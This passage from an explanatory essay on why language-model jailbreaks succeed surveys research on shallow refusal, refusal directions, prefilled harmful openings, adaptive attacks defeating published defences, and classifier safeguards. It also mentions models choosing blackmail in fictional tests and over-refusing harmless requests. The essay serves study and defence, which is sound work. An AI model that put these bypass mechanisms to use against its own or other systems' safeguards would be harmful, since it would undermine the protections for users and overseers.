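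average-case failure = Σ D(P) × f(P), summed over all prompts

worst-case failure = the largest f(P) for any prompt.

Suppose readers send the publisher's chatbot ten million questions, and ten of them use a phrasing that always makes it name the murderer. The average-case failure rate is one in a million, and the worst-case rate is 100%. Safety training reduces the average failure rate over the prompts in its training data. A phrasing absent from that data has no direct effect on this average, so the model will refuse it only if refusal generalises from other phrasings. A jailbreak search ignores how often a prompt occurs, D(P), and looks for one with a high failure rate, f(P). Since the search may miss the worst prompt, its success rate gives only a lower bound on worst-case failure.

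In 2023, models that refused almost all harmful requests as written could already be made to answer them in altered form. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) took 32 harmful requests from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used on their own models. Sent unaltered, one of the 32 succeeded against GPT-4 and none against Claude v1.3. They then tried 28 fixed ways of altering each request and read the replies themselves. On both models, every request succeeded in at least one altered form. They also tested the three strongest attacks on 317 new requests, chosen because both models refused them. At least one attack succeeded on 96% of these requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. Both models are now obsolete, but later explanations still start from this gap between unaltered and altered requests.

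A jailbreak does not show that a model has harmful aims of its own, because the harmful purpose comes from the person writing the prompt. Researchers test for harmful aims separately, for example by putting a model in a fictional office and checking whether it blackmails someone without being asked to. A model could pass those tests and still be easy to jailbreak, or fail them and be hard to jailbreak.

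### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations. The first, competing objectives, has three premises:

1. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests.
2. Some prompts bring these objectives into conflict.
3. Training balances the objectives instead of always putting refusal first, so refusal loses on some of those prompts.

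The usual form of reinforcement learning shows how this balance works. It rewards good replies but also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour:

objective = reward − c × (divergence from the original model),

where c sets the size of the penalty. If training reaches the exact optimum of this formula, the result is

new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × e^(reward/c).

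Suppose c is 0.1, the original model was equally likely to refuse or answer, and a refusal earns one point more than a harmful answer. Training makes the refusal e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the answer. But if someone finds a prompt that the original model was 22,000 times as likely to answer as to refuse, the trained model is equally likely to do either. The probability of a harmful answer never reaches zero unless it was zero in the original model. Real training only approximates this optimum, and the reward may also change with the prompt, but the calculation shows how a model can strongly prefer refusing and still answer some harmful prompts.

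Wei's group tested the explanation with pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one set of instructions conflicted with refusing. Against GPT-4, the conflicting version of the first pair succeeded on 22% of the 32 requests and the other version on 6%. For the second pair, the figures were 25% and 0%. Against Claude, neither version of the first pair succeeded on any request, while the figures for the second pair were 16% and 0%. The nonzero differences amount to between five and eight requests each. The results support the idea that conflict matters, but they also show that a developer can build a model that resists some conflicting instructions.

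Changing the reward can remove part of the conflict. For GPT-5, OpenAI's formula multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score (h × s), so a harmful answer gets no credit for being helpful when the scores are accurate. The formula does not directly remove the model's tendency to continue text plausibly, which comes from the first stage of training.

### Mismatched generalisation

The second explanation is that a model's general abilities may generalise further than its refusals. The model learns those abilities from an enormous range of text, and later learns to refuse from a much smaller and narrower set of examples. If so, some prompts will be clear enough for the model to answer but too unfamiliar to trigger a refusal.

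Wei and colleagues found a case in which greater ability made a model easier to jailbreak. When requests were rewritten in a certain way, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of them and harmful answers to 3%. The more capable GPT-4 could read the rewritten requests and gave harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover, so scale alone would not solve the problem. However, Panfilov and colleagues later found that more capable models were usually harder to jailbreak for an attacker of a given ability.

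Claude v1.3 provided a second piece of evidence. Its developer had apparently trained it to refuse one family of attacks, and every attack in that family failed. But the training had covered a recognisable style of prompt, so the model also refused a harmless control request in that style, while still giving in to other families of attack.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support from compound attacks. It hypothesizes that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because the combination is less like anything in the safety training. Compound attacks were also the strongest in Wei's tests. However, competing objectives could explain the same result, since each added instruction can give the model another reason not to refuse.

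These explanations are hard to test separately. After a jailbreak succeeds, one can nearly always say that refusal failed to generalise to that prompt, which mostly restates the result. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to make the idea more precise by classifying attacks according to which kinds of language each stage of training covered, but it still describes the specific reasons for jailbreaks as insufficiently understood. A better test is to change the safety training and see whether behaviour improves on cases unlike the new training examples.

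### Anthropic's evidence on generalisation

Anthropic has run experiments of this kind on harmful aims rather than jailbreaks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, rather than training that had accidentally encouraged the behaviour. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the dilemmas had the model use software tools. Where safety training covered too little, the model apparently fell back on what it had learned from text about how AI characters behave.

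Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave in dilemmas very similar to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding explicit ethical reasoning to the examples lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail, yet it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

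Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked better, although they looked quite different from the test. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test result as much as about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did better in the separate audit. Variety helped even when it seemed irrelevant. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary harmful-request training sped up improvement on the dilemmas, although the model never needed the tools.

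Examples may also not be enough because a model can evidently draw different lessons from the same good replies. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models that received identical alignment training adopted different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they had been trained on beforehand. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) still described Anthropic's alignment training as often generalising poorly and changing Claude's character only in narrow contexts.

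These findings make mismatched generalisation a more plausible explanation for jailbreaks, but only by analogy, because a dilemma that may lead a model to act badly is different from a prompt that someone has optimised to defeat it. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem such as one specific jailbreak. They warn that a developer may fix the cases in a test, see the score improve and lose the means of detecting the wider problem.

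### Refusal decided in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. If the model starts with something other than a refusal, it continues much as it would have without safety training, so a jailbreak only has to change how the reply begins.

The probability of a whole reply is a product:

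p(harmful reply) = p(its first token) × p(the rest, given the first token).

Suppose these factors are 0.5 and 0.8 before safety training, so the harmful reply has a probability of 0.4. If training reduces the first factor to 0.0001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability falls to 0.00008. The model now looks very safe, but once it produces the first token of the harmful reply, the rest is as likely to follow as it was before training.

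Qi's group found this pattern in Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open models. When they compared each safety-trained model with its original version on harmful replies, the next-token probabilities differed most at the first few positions. The safety-trained Llama 2 also began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. Starting a reply with a refusal phrase prevented most harmful answers even without safety training. The original Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its replies this way, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

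The reverse intervention was just as effective. When the reply already began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens in 57.0%. An ordinary chat window doesn't let users control the start of the reply, so a black-box search has to achieve the same effect through the prompt. GCG directly optimises the prompt to make the reply open with agreement.

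The weakness could arise from how models are trained. People who write example answers for training rarely write one that starts helping with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it reliably refuses from the first word, it almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one.

To test the causal claim, the researchers trained Llama 2 on 256 harmful requests with replies that often began harmfully and then turned into a refusal. When replies were made to start with five harmful tokens, the harmful rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% after this training, and GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Half of the training examples were ordinary refusals from the first word, so some of the improvement could come from the extra safety training. GCG's remaining successes suggest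 that refusals that depend on the first few tokens are only part of the problem.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found a similar relationship between depth and resistance when it compared a standard training method with one that introduces examples in stages. Across three models, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method. The staged models also resisted harmful openings better. Because the two training methods can differ in more than depth, this is weaker evidence that depth causes resistance than Qi's intervention.

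Models that reason before replying may need a different explanation. Their first tokens are part of the reasoning, and whether they refuse could be determined at any point in it. The results on Llama 2 can't show whether refusal is determined as early in these models.

### Refusal as a direction inside the model

Other researchers have looked for the decision to refuse inside the network. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points over 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages defines a direction:

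r = average for harmful instructions − average for harmless instructions.

They computed such a direction for each layer and several token positions, kept the one that controlled refusal best, and then intervened on it. To remove the direction, they subtracted from each internal state x its component along r:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If r̂ pointed along the first of two axes, the state (3, 4) would become (0, 4), and the rest of the information would stay intact. The researchers tried this on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without the direction, the models answered many harmful requests that they had refused. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

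If refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal activations, a jailbreak only needs to keep activation along that direction low. Arditi and colleagues found preliminary signs that GCG-style suffixes do this. But in Llama 2, something besides that direction also supported refusal. After they removed the direction from the smallest Llama 2 model, it answered 79.9% of harmful requests without its usual system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 22.6% with it. For the largest Llama 2 model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models complied at similar rates with or without a system prompt.

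Later work has found that refusal involves more than one direction. According to the review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of unclear requests. The directions differed, and removing one left other components of refusal in place. Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect. The model refused more bad requests, but also more good ones. The paper's explanation is that the kinds of refusal share a common core and differ mainly in style.

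Other studies distinguish recognising harm from refusing. *Minionese* also describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, at different positions in the prompt. Under some jailbreaks, the model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found that the further a model got into a harmful answer, the more clearly its internal state marked the content as harmful. This signal was strong only at the special tokens that normally introduce a reply, which the researchers inserted partway through the answer, and weak at the answer's ordinary words.

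Mismatched generalisation could mean that the model fails to recognise a disguised request as harmful, in which case it needs better understanding. It could also mean that the model recognises the harm and answers anyway, in which case what it detects needs a stronger connection to what it does. Both probably occur, and a success rate can't distinguish them.

### What the explanations predict about search

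The first two explanations best fit the readable rewrites that PAIR and TAP produce. These rewrites give a request a new context and purpose, which may put it outside the safety training or give the model a competing reason to answer. The refusal direction adds a possible mechanism, since a new framing might move the model's internal state away from the region that triggers refusal. Shallow refusal explains less here, because it implies that changing the opening of the model's reply is enough but doesn't explain which rewrites will do that.

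If random variation worked only by giving the model more chances to produce a lucky first token, repeating the same request should work about as well as altering it. In the best-of-N experiments, altering it worked much better. But Qi's group found that an attack on Llama 2 that varied only the sampling settings succeeded on 84.3% of one set of requests. Their deeper training reduced this to 1.0%. Both sampling and changes to the request can matter, to different degrees in different models.

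The fitted values in Biroli's trap model suggest that post-training raises the barrier between safe and unsafe replies. For the original version of Qwen2.5 7B, the average barrier was 0.72, which corresponds to a chance of e^(−0.72), or about 49%, that one try at a typical request gives an unsafe reply. For the version trained as an assistant, the average barrier was 4.40, which lowers that chance to about 1.2%.

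The barriers also became much less uniform, with their standard deviation rising from 0.32 to 1.76. In the assistant version, a request one standard deviation easier than average has about a 7% chance of succeeding per try, and one that is a standard deviation harder has about a 0.2% chance. In the original version, the corresponding chances are 67% and 35%. The comparison is rough, because Biroli adjusted the amount of noise for each model and assistant training covers more than safety. But it shows that training can greatly reduce the typical risk while leaving some requests far less protected than others.

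Mismatched generalisation fits the suggestion by Chao and colleagues that jailbreaks transfer because similarly trained models share weaknesses. Jailbreaks should carry over when two developers have left the same gap, but not when one of them has closed it. In Wei's test with 317 requests, one attack succeeded on 93% of requests against GPT-4 and 87% against Claude, and another succeeded on 86% and 89%. A third succeeded on 86% against GPT-4 but never against Claude, whose developer had evidently covered that style of attack. The researchers picked these three because they did best in an earlier test on the same models, so the results don't cleanly test transfer to an unseen model. They do fit the mixed record of transfer elsewhere.

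The existence of a refusal direction in 13 models does not by itself predict that jailbreaks will transfer between them, because the prompts that suppress that direction could differ from model to model.

### A theoretical argument for a limit

These explanations concern particular training methods, which developers can improve. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue for a more general limit in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. In its popular form, their claim is that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will bring that behaviour out.

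The theorem needs more than this. It treats the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good.

The weight α is the share of the bad component before any prompt, and it may be tiny. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1. A further assumption is that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever prompt it receives. Another is that the components stay distinguishable, meaning that each new sentence drawn from P_bad raises log(P_bad/P_good) by more than a fixed amount β on average.

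Under these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt of

n = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε. The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text:

1. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad component after a prompt s are α/(1 − α) × P_bad(s)/P_good(s).
2. If the sentences of s come from P_bad, the logarithm of the second factor averages more than βn after n sentences. At least one prompt must reach this average.
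3. For that prompt, the odds exceed α/(1 − α) × e^(βn). A large enough n outweighs any α above zero.
4. The model then continues almost exactly as the bad component would, and by assumption that component behaves badly.

Suppose the publisher's chatbot is a mixture of a discreet librarian and a gossip, where the gossip has a weight α of one in a million. Each gossipy sentence in the prompt is 20 times as likely to come from the gossip as from the librarian. After one such sentence, the odds are about 50,000 to 1 in favour of the librarian. After five, they are 3.2 to 1 in favour of the gossip, and after six they are 64 to 1. If the gossip's weight were a thousand times smaller, the prompt would need only two or three more sentences, because the required length grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

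Wolf and colleagues extend the argument to some common protections. The jailbreak prompt must grow in proportion to the length of any fixed protective instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the user has to write more. A developer could also generate k replies and show only the best-behaved one, but this adds only log(k)/β sentences to the required prompt, or about 1.4 for k = 1,000 and β = 5.

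*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a different kind of limit, the highest average reward that training can achieve for a given amount of change from the original model. It finds that generating several replies and keeping the best comes close to that limit. Because the limit is on average reward, even a model that reached it could fail completely on some prompts.

### Whether the assumptions hold

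A nonzero probability of harmful text is not enough to establish the mixture with α above zero. Language models normally give every token some probability, so every harmful text has some probability too. But a chatbot that ignored its input could have a one-in-a-million chance of naming the murderer before each sentence. Someone could get the name by trying millions of times, but no prompt would make it more likely.

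The theorem does not apply to this chatbot because the chatbot has no persistent bad component. A component that kept naming the murderer would have to account for a fixed share of all long texts, but the probability of a text full of such sentences shrinks towards zero as the text grows. The theorem therefore depends on the assumption that bad behaviour belongs to a mode that stays on once a prompt has switched it on.

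Real language models resemble this more than they resemble the chatbot that ignores its input. They readily continue in the style of the preceding text, and Arditi's results suggest that refusal in many models depends on something like a switch. Wolf's group also tested the dynamics on Llama 2 13B. They trained a copy of the model to behave badly and used it in place of P_bad, because nobody knows how to extract a real component. As they fed the original model more sentences written by the copy, its behaviour moved towards the copy's. Their fitted values gave log(1/α)/β ≈ 3 sentences, close to the length at which the model's behaviour changed. Llama 2's default protective instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

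The behaviours in these experiments were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, attitudes that a model can pick up from a few sentences of text. Giving a complete and accurate answer to a dangerous technical question is different, because the theorem guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, not that a useful answer will follow. The proof also uses prompts made of text typical of the bad behaviour. Such text is easy to write for an attitude, but for dangerous instructions the person asking might have to supply much of what they wanted to learn. Shorter or less revealing prompts may exist, but the proof does not provide them.

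The assumption that the bad component misbehaves after every prompt is also very strong, and testing a few behaviours can't confirm it. The theorem also doesn't show that a black-box search could find the prompt, and Wolf and colleagues needed a specially trained copy of the model to write theirs.

If their estimates are right, limiting prompt length would not help much. Across the Llama models and behaviours they tested, log(1/α) was roughly 18 to 30 and β was 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives prompt lengths of about one to seven sentences, far less than any current model accepts. At β = 5, the guarantee would require 1,000 sentences only if α were about e^(−5,000).

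Safety training may lower α but raise β. The estimated β was about five times larger for the safety-trained Llama 2 than for the original model. If training lowered α from e^(−10) to e^(−25) but raised β from 4 to 20, log(1/α)/β would fall from 2.5 sentences to 1.25. Bad behaviour would then be far rarer on ordinary prompts but easier to bring out with a chosen one. Wolf's group presents this as a conjecture, and the estimates can't settle it because they rely on a substitute for P_bad.

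The estimates show why ordinary testing could miss such a component. With log(1/α) between 18 and 30, the component would account for between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion of the texts the model produces without a prompt.

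## What stronger training and added defences change

If ordinary testing can miss rare but severe failures, a low failure rate doesn't show that a new defence works. Computer security researchers instead measure the minimum resources an attacker needs to succeed.

### Robustness as a cost

Let cost(A, s) be what someone must spend for attack A to succeed on a share s of requests. The cost can be in queries, computing power, money or expert time. The robustness of a system is then

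R(s) = the smallest cost(A, s) over all attacks A.

Nobody can try every attack, so testing can only put an upper limit on R. Suppose the publisher tests its chatbot with 500 well-known jailbreak prompts and none of them works. A TAP search then gets a murderer's name after 200 queries, and an experienced tester gets one by hand in ten minutes. The chatbot's robustness, measured in expert time, is at most ten minutes, and a more skilled tester might lower that limit. The first test doesn't raise it, because it shows only that those 500 prompts don't work.

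The 500 prompts are a fixed test set, meaning that the attacks existed before the defence did. Such sets are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for noticing when an update has made a model worse. xAI (2026) tested its model Grok 4.20 on a fixed internal set of single-message jailbreak templates, and also gave outside testers an early version to attack. An adaptive attack is one that someone designs or tunes against the particular defence. PAIR and TAP in their standard form fall between the two, since they respond to the target's replies but don't take into account how its defences work.

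Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this difference matters in *The Attacker Moves Second* by attacking 12 published defences. In the original tests of most of these defences, attacks had succeeded at rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the type of attack that seemed most promising, tuned it and ran it with a large amount of computing power. They also checked the successful attacks by hand.

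None of the 12 defences held up against adaptive attacks. Two of them add protective instructions to the prompt. Attacks from a fixed test set had succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three others had trained a model on known attacks, and adaptive attacks beat them 96% to 100% of the time. Filters did little better, although the attackers had more information than an ordinary user would. One defence relied partly on keeping its workings secret. A general search beat it 76% of the time, and a search that used knowledge of how it worked beat it 95% of the time.

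Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the others address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. But the two jailbreak defences did no better than the rest. Attacks succeeded on 98% of HarmBench requests against one and 100% against the other.

The study was also designed to test whether each defence could be beaten, not to measure how much effort that would take. It therefore shows that R was below what the researchers used, but not how far below. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence does not provide real security if a cluster of processors can beat it in a day. That standard is reasonable for a secret that must never get out, but it is less useful for choosing between two imperfect defences, one of which might take a hundred times as much effort to beat as the other.

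The group also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who together outperformed automated search. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case. Hundreds of people trying different ideas have an advantage over one program, but developers also have to defend against hundreds of people.

### Training on attacks found by search

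The simplest use of a jailbreak search is to collect the prompts it finds and train the model to refuse them. When Samvelyan and colleagues did this with Rainbow Teaming, the retrained model resisted almost all the prompts from the earlier searches that had been left out of training, but a new search still found many that worked. Testing only on the fixed set of old prompts would have missed these attacks.

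Adversarial training tries to close this gap by running the search during training. It looks for the model weights θ that minimise

average over requests of [the largest loss(θ, P) over prompts P for that request],

where the loss is high if the model gives a forbidden answer. The part in brackets is a jailbreak search. Its result changes whenever the weights change, so in principle the developer must repeat the whole search after every training step. With GCG, that would take 256,000 evaluations per request each time.

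When Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench in 2024, they found a way to train a model against attacks with less computation. They kept a pool of GCG suffixes and improved some of them a little at each step, instead of starting again. The resulting model resisted GCG much better than other open models of its day, but PAIR and TAP still often succeeded against it. Nasr's group describes the same pattern in image recognition, where training on attacks prepared in advance soon fails. Training on attacks optimised during training does protect a model, but only against the types of attack it includes.

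Self-play training is one way to include readable attacks. It trains an attacker model and the target together, rewarding the attacker for jailbreaks and the target for resisting them. As the target improves, the attacker has to look for new attacks. However, the attacker may settle on one weak spot, as the question-writing model did in the 2022 experiments by Perez and colleagues. The target may also learn to refuse everything, unless the training includes harmless requests that it must answer.

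Large developers now search for weaknesses continually. Google DeepMind (2025) built an automated system to attack its Gemini models with prompt injections, because searching by hand was too slow for models that change so quickly. OpenAI has concentrated on jailbreaks, and credits new training techniques for GPT-6 Astra's improved resistance to them. On jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safety overview adds that the improvement extends to longer interactions.

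The share of requests that got past refusal therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five. Suppose each new prompt independently had these chances of success. An attacker would then need two prompts for at least an even chance against the older model, and eight against the newer one. Real prompts are not independent, and the hardest requests might need far more than eight. But the example shows how a large improvement on a set of tests can correspond to a modest increase in an attacker's work.

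In experiments on text classifiers, Howe and colleagues compared how much attackers and defenders gain from extra computing power. More computing power steadily raised the success of attacks, even against models with adversarial training, and it helped the attacker more than the defender at every model size they studied. They also found signs that larger models with adversarial training might eventually give the defender the advantage.

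These experiments used classifiers, not chatbots, so they are only suggestive. The comparison also leaves out that a developer trains a model once to protect every conversation, whereas each attacker has to run a separate search unless attackers share what they find. A defender could therefore get less from each unit of computing power than an attacker does and still make most attacks too expensive to be worthwhile.

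### Reasoning about the policy before answering

Another approach is to have a model reason about its safety policy before it replies. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment, and the first stage of GPT-5's training works this way. AISI lists the technique among the measures that preceded large improvements in some companies' safeguards.

Reasoning before replying should help. If refusal normally depends on the first few words of a reply, reasoning first gives the model more chances to notice a problem. It could also help with unfamiliar wordings, because a chatbot that works out what its answer would reveal might realise that "Who is missing from the sequel?" is a question about the murderer, even if nothing like it appeared in training.

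However, reasoning does not by itself make a model safe. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys that found the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 easier to jailbreak than ordinary models. It also cites studies that made reasoning models safer by removing the reasoning, but this destroyed the ability that makes them useful.

To find out how safe reasoning differs from unsafe reasoning, the group sorted passages from both into four kinds: questions about whether to continue, harmful content, refusals and neutral statements. Safe replies often contained questions, while unsafe replies almost never did. Questions were also the most likely of the four to lead directly to a refusal.

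This is only a correlation, so the researchers tested it by inserting such questions themselves. They chose the moment by measuring entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next token:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over all tokens v.

The entropy H is about 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely, and about 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. Kim's group interprets low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a line of reasoning. When H falls below a threshold at the end of a line, their program adds a short reminder to consider safety, without changing the model's weights. It does this up to a fixed number of times.

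On HarmBench requests, the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 rated safe rose from 45.0% to 90.5% for a DeepSeek-R1 model with seven billion parameters, and from 57.5% to 95.0% for the eight-billion-parameter version. A rival method that trains the model on examples of safe reasoning reached 70.0% on the smaller model and 75.0% on the larger one. These small models could recognise many of the harmful requests they were answering, but needed something to make them use that ability.

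The figures come from fixed sets of requests and an automated judge, so they don't show how much effort an adaptive attack would take. An attacker who knew about the reminders could look for prompts that lead the model to dismiss them. Models trained to reason about safety have also had mixed results against automated search. Every method in the TRAP comparison failed against GPT-OSS 120B, for example, but other searches succeeded.

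### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A developer can also add a separate model that reads the conversation and blocks what looks harmful. An input classifier checks the request and an output classifier checks the reply. With both in place, an attack must get past the target's own refusals and the classifiers:

p(success) = p(target answers) × p(classifiers allow it, given that the target answers).

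Suppose a prompt has a 10% chance of getting the publisher's chatbot to name the murderer, and a classifier misses 5% of replies that do so. The chance that the name reaches the user is then 0.5%, provided the classifier is as accurate on this reply as on others. If the framing that worked on the chatbot also works on the classifier, the classifier could miss 50% of such replies, which would raise the chance to 5%. Two layers therefore help most when they have different weaknesses.

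Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. The developer writes a constitution, which is a list of what is allowed and forbidden in some area. A language model uses the list to generate many examples of both, in varied styles, and the developer trains the classifiers on them. If the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. The output classifier checks the reply as the target produces it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

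Anthropic reported that the system increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A successor, published in 2026, reduced both. It runs a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on exchanges that look suspicious, so the average cost is

cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the expensive check.

If the first check uses 1% as much computation as the reply, the second uses 25%, and the first sends 4% of exchanges to the second, the two checks together add an average of 1% + 0.04 × 25%, or 2%. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic, and 40 times less computation than a version that did not divide the work this way.

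A classifier gives each exchange a score and blocks those above a threshold. Since harmful requests are rare, a small change in the threshold can affect a great many harmless users. Suppose the publisher's chatbot gets a million questions, of which 100 try to extract an ending:

| Threshold | Attempts blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 of 100 | about 1,000 (0.1%) |
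| Strict | 99 of 100 | about 50,000 (5%) |

The strict setting stops nine more attempts and blocks about 49,000 more harmless questions. Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless and low-risk requests, which it calls a "safety margin". It gave Claude Fable 5 a larger margin for cybersecurity than its earlier models had. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because a request to find flaws in a program, for example, can come from someone who wants to repair them or someone who wants to exploit them.

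According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch in June and sometimes caught harmless requests. When they trigger, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. For someone with a harmless question, this is less annoying than a refusal. It also limits what an attacker can gain, because jailbreaking the weaker model yields only what that model can do.

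The drawbacks soon led to changes. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In September it released Fable 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) compares this model with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

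Developers can also improve this trade-off. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, but still got fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A more accurate classifier makes this possible because it can block more borderline cases while blocking fewer clearly harmless ones.

Developers can also reduce false refusals by considering who is asking. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two again share the same underlying model, and that organisations doing legitimate security or biomedical work can apply for access to Mythos. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also lists trusted access among the protections, along with training, safeguards that operate while the model runs, and enforcement against accounts. Such a programme lets a developer be stricter with unknown users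 without shutting out every professional.

Classifiers have not ended automated jailbreaking: AISI announced in February 2026 that an automated method could generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Patching, query limits and suspicious accounts

Even a successful jailbreak may not remain useful for long. A company that hosts its own model can detect or receive reports of a new method and block it. This matters most for universal jailbreaks, because whoever finds one can spread the cost over many requests:

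cost per answer = cost of finding the jailbreak / number of answers obtained before the fix.

Suppose a reader spends seven hours finding a framing that gets a model to reveal the ending of any novel. That works out to 42 minutes per ending if the publisher blocks the framing after ten novels, but only about 25 seconds if the publisher blocks it after 1,000. Faster patching can therefore increase the time an attacker spends per answer, even if new jailbreaks are no harder to find.

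In a statement on 12 June 2026, described by the security company Penligent, Anthropic said that the US government, AISI, private companies and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 before launch. None of them, it said, had found a universal jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber capabilities. Yet a jailbreak technique led the United States to impose export controls on the model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that by 1 July the model was available again with a new classifier, which blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases.

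The 99% figure shows that the patch dealt with the known technique. It says much less about variations that someone might develop in response.

Developers also have to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and a success rate counts them all equally. Anthropic has proposed a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. It adds up scores for four things:

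- how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain the method.

A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide is rated 0, whatever its other features. For example, if newspapers have already printed the ending of a novel, getting it from the chatbot does no further harm. The scale is an early draft, and reviewers can raise a rating above the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic also set up a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks, which could lead to faster fixes.

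Limits on queries act earlier, while the search is still under way. An attacker limited to ten attempts would succeed on about 19% of requests, compared with 78% for 10,000 attempts, based on the curve fitted to the best-of-N results against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A limit on all messages would also restrict ordinary users, so it makes more sense to limit the number of suspicious messages.

Suppose a company's monitors have a 20% chance of flagging each failed jailbreak attempt, and the company suspends an account at the third flag. An account would last 15 attempts on average. A PAIR search that used its full 90 queries would need about six accounts, and a TAP search that used all 340 would need about 23. A search limited to ten queries, like TRAP, would finish without a suspension about two-thirds of the time. Account limits therefore hinder inefficient searches most, and they become less effective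 as searches become more efficient.

A company can also respond before it suspends anyone. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher-risk and has trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for flagged users. Under these conditions, the model becomes harder to jailbreak as a search's failed attempts accumulate, so the laws for independent attempts would overestimate the attacker's success.

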